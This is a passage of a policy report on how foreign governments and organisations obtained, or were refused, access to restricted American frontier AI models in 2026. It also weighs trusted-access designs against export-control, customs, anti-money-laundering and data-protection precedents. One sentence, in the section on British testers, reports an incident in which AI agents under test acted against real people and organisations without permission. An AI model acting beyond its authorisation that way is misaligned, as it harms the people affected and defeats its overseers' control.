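Some of the bargaining continued outside the G7. By 1 July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope, frequency and level of a technology dialogue. Axios expected it to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". He evidently thought Washington might ask for changes to EU law in return for access.

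The United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G7, wanted a role in setting the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process", so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". This is a larger request than Europe's, because a country with full access to a model could still have no influence over who else gets it or when the access ends.

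In mid-July Bitter described a reported US-led coalition on AI that would work "through a 'trusted partner' program". This description combines two ideas with separate origins. Diplomats had discussed trusted partners as a way for foreigners to use American models, while Amodei and Hassabis had proposed the coalition to write rules. A government could join the coalition without receiving a model, or vice versa. No public document connects either idea with the "trusted partners" in the US executive order of 2 June.

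International organisations could also approach a company directly. According to Newsquawk, the Financial Times reported during the summit that OpenAI was in the process of giving GPT-5.5 to NATO and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Such an arrangement depends on the company agreeing and the US government not objecting, and it does not commit NATO's members to recognise one another's users.

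No official text establishing a trusted partners scheme had been found by early December 2026. The United States will have considerable control over whether the subject returns to the formal agenda, because it hosts the G20 in 2026 and takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027. In the growth statement, G7 leaders promised to continue some of their work in the G20, but only their work on trade and savings imbalances.

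### Pax Silica and the November accord

The United States has also been recruiting allies to a separate project, Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. It is non-binding, and about two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a republished Reuters report. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported new initiatives to expand it on 25 June.

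Joining Pax Silica did not give countries access to frontier models. The EU and several European governments signed up in the last week of June, while the United States was still keeping those models from them. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and find alternatives to the rest.

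A country can be valuable to Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement, because it has a mine, a port or a chip factory. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs because it could supply critical minerals. A trusted access scheme depends on whether users will keep their accounts secure and use the model lawfully, which a country's mineral deposits don't show.

Pax Silica may nevertheless show what Washington expects politically from its partners. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The letter warned that any of them that also joined China's rival framework would be excluded from the US-led coalition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*. If the United States applied the same rule to frontier models, a power company in Kazakhstan could lose access because its government had joined China's framework, even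 if the provider had vetted the company carefully. The draft letter did not propose this, but Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the United States already treats advanced models much as it treats chips, by deciding who receives them, on what terms and for which uses.

EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. This appears to be the same agreement as the Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration, although Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten signatories rather than nine. That report also mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Cargo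 checks may help to stop chip smuggling, but they don't establish who is logging in to a model.

The accord could conflict with a trusted access scheme, which has to let outsiders use AI technology, because an agreement to protect that technology gives members a reason to keep it within a small group. Hosted access reduces the conflict because the model weights stay with the provider, but the US government's concern in June was foreign use of hosted models.

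### The UN and China's rival organisation

Two other forums are based on the view that AI should be widely available. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Its topics include gaps in AI capacity between countries, open-source software and open AI models. Every member state can take part without first having to qualify as trusted, including the United States, China and countries with no large AI company. Taking part does not guarantee a country access to any AI model.

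China has made a more concrete proposal. On the day of the Evian lunch, *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat had called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. President Xi Jinping launched it in July as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and used it to promote China's open-weight technology as a challenge to American influence. As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both this organisation and Pax Silica.

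Open-weight models avoid the problem Macron raised at Evian, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Developing countries that doubt they would be included on an American list have reason to be interested in them, especially since Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These countries would still depend on China for later models, because a Chinese company could stop publishing new versions.

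Both China and the G7 have expressed support for open models. In their May declaration, the G7 digital ministers praised AI openness for spreading the technology and supporting research. They also published a "Vision" meant to give governments and developers clearer terms for different degrees of openness, which they hoped would help provide "access to a greater diversity of models". Two weeks later, the United States blocked foreigners from accessing two of the most capable models.

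## What access have countries outside the United States received?

By December 2026, government testers in Britain and the EU had examined Anthropic's Mythos models, and Anthropic had invited organisations in more than 15 countries to use one of them to secure their own software. OpenAI had also supplied models to both groups of testers. The companies provided this access themselves, but from June the US government could stop or delay it, and did so more than once. None of the access is known to result from an agreement between governments.

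### Project Glasswing abroad

Most of the foreign organisations invited to use Mythos joined through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that had received Mythos Preview in April (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new members maintained code that governments and other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company had worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but did not say whether officials had approved the list.

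Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The best guide to where they are is a Financial Times report that relied on one person familiar with the matter. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a summary of it. The report listed 14 countries friendly to the United States:

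- **Europe:** Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.
- **North America:** Canada.

The list shows that organisations in these countries were invited, not that their governments were. If a Japanese electricity company joined Glasswing, Japan's government would not get access as a result.

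Invited organisations did not get immediate access, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Ten days after the announcement, the US issued an order against access by foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) includes cyber defenders from partner countries among those affected. It is unclear how many of them lost a model they were already using, because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days and the June invitations were for the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

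Any Canadian organisation that had Mythos 5 lost access when Anthropic suspended the model for every customer worldwide. There is no good evidence of a separate measure against Canada. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Financial Times list identifies a Canadian member, so the effect on particular Canadian systems is unknown.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In a letter that Fortune quoted, Lutnick cleared "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, all of them American. After the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Axios reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with the Glasswing expansion.

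Foreign defenders again had less access than American ones after 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add international partners as quickly as possible. The export controls had ended two months earlier, but lifting them had not given foreign defenders equal access.

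The restriction applied more to the reduced safeguards than to the model itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 share an underlying model. A bank in Madrid could use Fable 5.1 for ordinary programming, but its security team would encounter safeguards that Mythos 5.1 relaxes for vetted users.

By November, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2, the newest version, through the Cyber Verification Program, according to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page does not specify which countries are eligible. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the programme's highest tier, so a foreign team seeking that tier has to satisfy both.

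### Britain's testers

Britain received access mainly to test models. Its institute, AISI, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Few other countries could run such evaluations at first, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), a republished article that draws on Politico's reporting.

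Testers can get deeper access than defenders. AISI runs its cyber tests with some safety filters disabled and a connection to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received unfinished versions of its systems, non-public configurations and internal security information. The company used their findings to improve its safeguards. But AISI's access does not give British hospitals or banks an AI model to protect their own networks with.

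Britain received no exemption from the June directive, despite its role as a tester. Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reported on 15 June that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for one. Two days later, Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, cited a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of this. That quote comes from a single anonymous source, but the organisations exempted on 26 June were all American, and Britain had to wait until the controls ended for everyone.

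In September, AISI's testing access also became uncertain. Jones (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. American testing organisations did receive the model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so British testers still had access to at least one new American model. The British government said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

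A tester that gets a model after release can still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before the public starts using the model. AISI can use the public version like any other customer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a version with the filters disabled.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*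 (Stan, 2026) also reported the request.

The policy the official described would delay British testing, not forbid it. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that policy if American officials had finished with the model first. The policy might also explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence shows whether Anthropic held that model back at the government's request or by its own choice.

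The administration dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to models without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The change does not require developers to share their models.

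AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so it still gets special access to OpenAI's newest models. The tests don't show whether it gets that access before release. It is not publicly known whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

The EU got a specialised cyber model from OpenAI before it got one from Anthropic. In early July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the EU already had GPT-5.5-Cyber and looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing.

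Those talks succeeded in September. "ENISA has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it," Regnier said on 10 September, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Regnier added that the cybersecurity agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Some reports had counted the EU as a Glasswing member since June. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), based on agency reports, explains the discrepancy by reporting that Anthropic had promised access three months before ENISA received it. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) describes several months of discussions between the company and the EU.

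The export controls account for only part of the delay. They lasted 18 days, and ENISA waited another ten weeks after they ended. During that time, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about its foreign partners and had its own security requirements, but neither side has publicly explained why it took so long.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 nine days before ENISA could use Mythos 5, and Nieuws.nl reported that the newer version remained closed to the agency. Anthropic followed with Mythos 5.2 in November. There has been no public confirmation that ENISA can use either version.

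ENISA is testing how well Mythos 5 finds vulnerabilities. The results could help the agency advise national authorities about which attacks to expect, but its testing does not give the EU's 27 member states access to the model. A French water company, for example, would still need its own place in Glasswing or its own approval from Anthropic.

### Finance ministers and banks

Financial authorities were among the first to worry about Mythos. Jones reports that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the original model because they feared that someone could use it to attack the global financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

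There is less evidence that these authorities asked for the model themselves, or that any of them received it. EU institutions openly demanded access, but Reuters reported in mid-June that no European bank had received Mythos. Several large American banks, by contrast, had joined OpenAI's programme by April.

A bank would use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software. Its supervisor does not run the bank's systems, so it would mainly want to learn how serious the threat was and whether banks were preparing for it. Test results from AISI or ENISA might give the supervisor much of what it needs, but they would not reveal the flaws in a particular bank's payment system.

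### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the main decisions on foreign access, including refusals.

| Who sought or received access | Date in 2026 | Model | Purpose | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | April | Mythos Preview | Testing | Anthropic; any US role is not public | AISI published its results |
| About 150 organisations, in more than 15 countries | From 2 June | Mythos Preview | Defending their own software | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Expansion continued after the June controls, but Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at launch |
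| British government | Mid-June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Exemption for British users | US government | Reportedly refused; controls ended for everyone on 30 June |
| EU | By 1 July | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not stated | OpenAI; any US role is not public | ENISA later received GPT-6 Astra |
| AISI, Britain | Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Testing | OpenAI; any US role is not public | AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra |
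| AISI, Britain | 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Testing before release | Anthropic; any US role is not public | Not submitted |
| ENISA, EU | Confirmed 10 September | Mythos 5 | Testing | Anthropic, after talks with the EU; any US role is not public | No confirmed access to later versions |
| AISI, Britain | Late September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Testing | US government asked both companies to wait | Request reportedly dropped by 11 October |
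| Security teams, eligible countries not stated | November | Mythos 5.2 | Security work | Anthropic, with US review for the highest tier | Applications open |

A company supplied the model in every case where a foreign body got one. How far the companies needed US permission is disputed. CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC's sources were right, US officials must have agreed to ENISA's access. Regnier credited that access only to the EU's "constructive engagement with Anthropic".

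Allies have not turned these arrangements into formal commitments. Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The US State Department nevertheless wanted every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", which left allies under pressure to use American models without any assurance that they could keep access to them.

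The public bodies in these cases received models mainly for testing, while the organisations that Anthropic chose for Glasswing received models to defend live systems. A government can therefore know a lot about a model that its country's power companies cannot use. Organisations can also have access to a model that their government knows little about. Japanese and Indian organisations were reportedly invited to join Glasswing, but there is no comparable public record of testing by their governments.

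The June directive shows that foreign users can lose a model with almost no notice, and the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict Anthropic's models again. Access can also become less useful when a newer version is released, because permission to use one version does not carry over to the next. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, and Anthropic released two newer versions between late August and the end of November.

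## How could a whole country qualify as trusted?

Every country has both legitimate users and criminals, so an applicant's nationality is weak evidence of how they will use a restricted model. A government can't vouch for the intentions of everyone on its territory, but it can offer institutions that make misuse less likely: police who investigate it, export controls that stop users from passing technology on, security vetting for people and companies, and officials who warn their partners when something goes wrong.

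A hypothetical example shows how much these institutions can matter. Suppose that 1 in 500 applicants from country A is malicious, compared with 1 in 100 from country B. Country A does no vetting, while country B has an authority that approves 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. Out of 10,000 applicants, the authority would approve 9,405 honest ones and 10 malicious ones, so about 1 in 940 of those approved would be malicious. A provider would therefore take less risk by serving the applicants B approved than by serving every applicant from A, even though malicious applicants are more common in B.

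The diplomats who discussed "trusted partners" at Evian named no criteria for choosing countries. But governments have long had to decide which countries to trust with weapons, cargo, money and personal data. In January 2025 the United States tried to do the same for AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models, and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips without restriction. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country was capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips from 2025 through 2027.

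The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies the choice of the eighteen allies on the grounds that they have "robust technology protection regimes" and technology industries aligned with US security and foreign policy interests. The regulation, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the countries by name and has no test for adding others.

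Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece were missing from the list, although all belong to NATO. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, inferred that the United States also applied a second, unofficial test, favouring allies whose export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. If so, Poland's government had no official way of knowing which of its laws or agencies fell short. Switzerland, Israel and India were also in the middle group, alongside Yemen.

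A government in the middle group could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with the US government on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Clean energy, unlike the other two, does not affect whether chips might reach China, so the arrangement partly rewarded countries for agreeing with US policy on other matters.

### Validated end users

The rule also let individual companies qualify as trusted "validated end users". A company headquartered in an allied country could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres in most of the world. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and allowed up to 320,000 advanced chips by 2027.

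Harithas counted 19 requirements for universal status. The main tests for both types were:

- **Record:** a history of secure operation and compliance with US export law, or a credible plan for both, along with respect for human rights.
- **Ties:** no joint work or other links with the foreign military and intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict.
- **Ownership:** no ownership, control or influence connected with an arms-embargoed country.
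- **Suppliers:** no dependence on certain advanced chips and network equipment made by companies from those countries.
- **Staff:** vetting of anyone who could enter a data centre unescorted, and a programme to detect insider threats.
- **Security:** an annual certificate from an accredited outside assessor.

BIS, the department's export control bureau, ran the programme, and the State, Defense and Energy departments helped review applications. Approved companies had to report twice a year, keep records for five years and open their sites to inspection. BIS could withdraw their status if they broke the conditions. It could also withdraw a company's national status if either government ended the arrangement between their countries, even if the company's data centre was well run.

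The rule largely did not cover hosted models. Validated companies could offer access to a model through an online interface unless the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on computers at home. A Polish hospital could therefore have used an American model even though Poland had a cap on chips. In June 2026, however, the department blocked hosted access to two Anthropic models for foreigners, including citizens of all eighteen favoured allies.

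A trusted access scheme could copy one feature of the control on weights, which covered only models that took more computing to train than a model as capable as the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improved, the threshold would have risen and older closed models would have become exempt. The chip caps had no such adjustment, so a country with a fixed allowance would have fallen further behind the frontier each year. Harithas calculated that 50,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard at the time, had the same computing power as only about 13,000 of its forthcoming GB300s.

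### How the rule ended

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Allies and industry had made similar complaints, and according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule*, critics also found the rule's language vague and doubted that anyone could enforce it.

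Harithas expected the countries in the middle group to drift away slowly rather than rebel. They might build a modest AI industry together, or turn to open-weight models, which the rule did not restrict and which Chinese companies were already publishing. The rule never took full effect, so nobody can tell whether it would have had this result, and Chinese open-weight models later spread without it.

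The rule stayed in the regulations after its withdrawal. BIS only told its staff not to enforce it, and companies were unsure which requirements still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. A year later BIS had to clarify that an older requirement had never lapsed. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company was in Singapore or Malaysia.

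The department drafted a replacement in early 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* that officials considered asking foreign countries for investment in US data centres, or for security guarantees, before approving exports of 200,000 chips or more. A country's willingness to invest is poor evidence that it could stop smuggling. The department dropped the draft on 13 March without giving a reason.

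BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same document added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and that BIS cited the risk of diversion. Recipients with a US parent company can be exempt from these requirements. The government had given up its list of favoured allies, but it still treated some countries as riskier than others.

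The US government has meanwhile tried approving companies instead of countries. Under the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department selects groups of mainly US companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) reports that 78 groups applied and that officials have wide discretion and no clearly defined criteria or scoring. Group members must not be under Chinese control. These checks apply to the sellers, so they would not help a provider decide whether a foreign hospital is a safe customer.

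### Arms exports under AUKUS

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has a more explicit test. Section 126.7 of the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations has allowed many defence exports between the three countries without a licence since 1 September 2024. Before the exemption could take effect, Congress required the State Department to certify that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to American ones and offered US exporters a similar exemption. The department declined in April 2024 but certified both countries in August.

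The exemption has filters for organisations and items as well as countries, so certification did not admit every British or Australian company. Both parties to a transfer must be either registered US exporters or "authorised users", which enrol through their own governments and appear on a list held by the State Department. A company that leaves the list can no longer receive goods under the exemption. The goods must stay within the three countries, and a separate list excludes the most sensitive technologies, so a country can qualify as trusted and still not receive what it most wants. Defence companies complained that the list of exclusions was too long.

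An older US exemption for Canada shows how a country can lose trusted status and recover it. In 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed the exemption after finding that some goods had passed through Canada to countries that were not supposed to have them. Canada then set up a programme to register and screen companies that handled controlled goods, and the United States restored much of the exemption in 2001. Canada could repair the relationship because it knew which institution the Americans wanted it to fix.

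### Trusted traders in customs

Customs authorities rely on each other's vetting of individual companies. In the European Union, an "authorised economic operator" is a trader that faces fewer inspections because customs officials have checked it in advance. Article 39 of the Union Customs Code requires a clean record on customs and tax, well-controlled operations, financial solvency and, depending on the type of status, professional competence or adequate security. The national customs authority decides whether a trader qualifies, and every other EU country must accept its decision. The authority can also suspend or revoke the status.

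The EU and the United States agreed in 2012 to recognise each other's trusted-trader programmes. US officials count a European trader's status in its favour when they assess a shipment's risk. They can still open any container, and recognition doesn't let the trader import anything the law forbids.

Partial trust would suit a hosted AI model because the provider could accept Denmark's approval of a hospital as a reason to lower its safeguards and still monitor the hospital's requests. The provider would give up much more control if it treated Denmark's approval as final.

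Under mutual recognition, the least careful authority can let a company into the whole system. In 2023, the European Court of Auditors reported that EU countries were applying the authorised economic operator programme unevenly, even though they share a customs code. Countries that share no law on AI access would find it harder to keep their standards the same.

### Peer evaluation by the FATF

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to combat money laundering, judges institutions most directly. Experts from other countries check each country's laws against the FATF's 40 recommendations. They also visit the country and rate how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigators pursuing money launderers and authorities cooperating with foreign counterparts. The FATF's members then discuss the experts' report and adopt it by consensus.

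The second set of ratings matters because a government can pass a law much faster than it can train people to enforce it. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, but that many of them still struggled to get results. In a similar evaluation for AI access, assessors would check whether stealing an account was a crime and whether police had ever investigated such a theft.

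The FATF can put a country with serious failings on its "grey list", with an agreed plan to correct them, or on its blacklist. Listing can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The FATF has also studied "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of customers to avoid assessing them one by one. AI providers might do the same if a country got a poor rating, because refusing all its hospitals, for example, would take less work than checking each one.

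### Data protection and the courts

Under Article 45 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there without further safeguards. The Commission examines the country's data protection law, its independent regulator, people's ability to go to court, and the limits on access by police and intelligence agencies. It must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

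Of the five arrangements, this one deals most with what the partner government itself might do. The same concern applies to AI. Even in an allied country with good police and strict export controls, an intelligence agency could press a hospital's contractor to hand over its account, or use a model it received for defence to break into foreign networks.

The EU's Court of Justice has twice annulled decisions that let data flow to the United States, first under the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015 and then under its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. In the second case, it found that US surveillance law did not limit the collection of Europeans' data to what was strictly necessary and gave them no effective remedy. The judgment took effect at once for the more than 5,000 companies that had signed up. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September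 2025 against a challenge from Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

Both annulled decisions combined a judgement about the country with a list of organisations, because only American companies that certified their own compliance could receive data under them. The companies' promises could not make up for US surveillance law. Vetting organisations alone is therefore seriously limited, because a provider can check a company thoroughly and still miss what the company's government can force it to do.

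Adequacy can also be partial or temporary. The Commission's decision on Canada covers only organisations subject to the country's commercial privacy law, and its first decision on the United Kingdom had an expiry date. A trusted access scheme could similarly recognise, for a fixed period, a country's vetting of hospitals and electricity companies but not of software start-ups.

### What would carry over to AI

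AUKUS and the data arrangements approve a country's institutions and then limit access to listed organisations within it, so neither has to assume that everyone there is honest. An AI access scheme could do the same. Canada's experience also supports publishing the criteria, since a government that knows why it failed to meet them can correct the problem.

The timing of peer evaluations and adequacy reviews is harder to copy. They happen years apart, but an approval tied to one version of a model would soon be out of date, as ENISA found with Mythos 5. Police forces and vetting agencies change more slowly than models, so governments could review each other's institutions every few years and grant access to a class of capability, such as cyber models with reduced safeguards. An approved hospital could then move to each new version without a new negotiation. If a new model were much more dangerous,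 the provider would need a way to put it in a higher class.

There would also be less evidence at first. Customs officials can look at years of shipments, and FATF evaluators can count prosecutions, but few countries have much experience investigating the misuse of restricted AI models. Evaluators would initially have to rely on a country's record in related work, such as cybercrime and export control.

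The largest difference between hosted AI access and exported goods is that a provider can end access at once. An exporter can't recall a missile part from a warehouse abroad, so it must be confident in the recipient before shipping. An AI provider can admit a hospital with less certainty and end its access later if that proves to be a mistake, although it can't retrieve an exploit that someone has already copied.

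The same power makes a promise of access less credible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares frontier models with GPS, the US satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

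One recommendation for smaller countries is to negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee could work like customs recognition, which lets officials stop one trader's cargo without ending the agreement with the trader's country. The US directive of June 2026 made no such distinction.

### Three designs and one hospital

Suppose a hospital group in Denmark wants to use a restricted American model to find flaws in its network. The group owns the network, but a contractor runs it. The contractor is a Danish company whose parent company is headquartered in India, and some of the contractor's engineers work there.

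The Diffusion Rule included Denmark among its eighteen allies, so the hospital group would qualify immediately under a similar country list. The contractor would also qualify if the list considered only location, because it is in Denmark. It would fail if the list also considered where its ultimate parent is headquartered, as the Diffusion Rule did, because the parent is in India, which was not among the favoured countries. In that case, the engineers who understand the hospital's network could not use the model, even though the hospital could.

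Other tests in US export rules would give different answers. Under a rule that BIS adopted in September 2025, the restrictions on companies on certain US blacklists also apply to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. If two blacklisted companies owned 30% and 20% of the contractor, the restrictions would apply to it. An ordinary Indian parent company would not trigger them. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts ‘50% Rule’* (2025).

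A nationality test, like the US deemed export rule, would apply to individual engineers, so a Danish engineer in Copenhagen might pass while an Indian colleague at the next desk fails. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a model couldn't reliably check a user's citizenship or location. Anyone drawing up a country list therefore has to choose between location, ownership and citizenship before the list can be used to decide applications.

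Under a scheme that listed vetted organisations from any country, the provider or the US government would examine the hospital group directly, much as OpenAI examines businesses now. A Polish hospital would have the same chance of approval as a Danish one. If the hospital's contract covered only its own personnel, as OpenAI's does, the contractor would need separate approval. Once approved, the contractor could serve several hospitals, as OpenAI's security partners do.

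The vetter would have to understand company records in Denmark and India and find out whether the contractor's engineers were reliable. It could ask the contractor for a technology control plan, which universities and defence companies use when foreign staff work near controlled technology. Just Security lists staff screening, access logs, training and regular audits among the usual contents of these plans. A vetter in Washington would find it hard to confirm that the contractor followed the plan, and would have to repeat the work for thousands of foreign hospitals, banks and water companies.

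Under national vetting with mutual recognition, a Danish authority would vet the hospital group and the contractor, and the United States would accept its decisions. Danish officials can read the company registers, visit the hospital and ask their own police and security services about the contractor. They also have a better idea of where an attack on a hospital would do the country the most harm. If the hospital later replaced its contractor, it would report the change to an authority in its own country and language.

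The engineers in India would still be a problem, because Danish officials have no authority to inspect an office there. The agreement could limit access to staff in Denmark, much as the AUKUS exemption keeps goods within three countries. Or it could accept checks by an Indian authority, but then the United States would have to trust India's vetting as well. Denmark might also approve its own hospitals too easily, because they would benefit from access while a leaked exploit could do damage anywhere. Peer evaluations like the FATF's would help expose this leniency.

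The three designs would also react differently to later events.

| Event | Country list | List of organisations | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar hospital in Poland applies, and Poland is not on the country list | No access | The same checks as for the Danish hospital | Access only if the United States recognises a Polish authority |
| A Chinese company buys the contractor's parent | The hospital keeps access; the contractor may lose it under an ownership test | The vetter must discover the sale and reassess the contractor | Denmark reassesses the contractor and tells the United States |
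| One of the contractor's engineers misuses the model | The list offers no penalty short of removing Denmark | The vetter suspends the contractor | The provider suspends the contractor and Denmark investigates |
| Denmark and the United States quarrel | Every Danish user could lose access | The hospital keeps access unless Washington intervenes | Every Danish approval is at risk |

A provider could close the engineer's account under any of the designs. But if a scheme relies only on a country list, nobody has assessed the contractor, so nobody has a file to reopen or a duty to find out what went wrong.

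Mutual recognition suits the hospital best on most of these points, but it would take the longest to set up. After the AUKUS law passed, the State Department took about eight months to certify two of America's closest allies, both of which already had export control agencies. Few countries have an authority that knows how to vet users of AI models. Smaller countries could share one, but they would then depend on each other's honesty, as EU countries do in customs.

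A list of organisations could start sooner, because companies already run such lists. Governments could then hand over the vetting country by country as they gained confidence in each other's authorities. The Danish hospital could keep its approval while Danish officials took over the checks on its contractor. A Polish hospital could continue to apply directly, without waiting for Poland and the United States to reach an agreement.

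## Can anyone verify who is using a model across borders?

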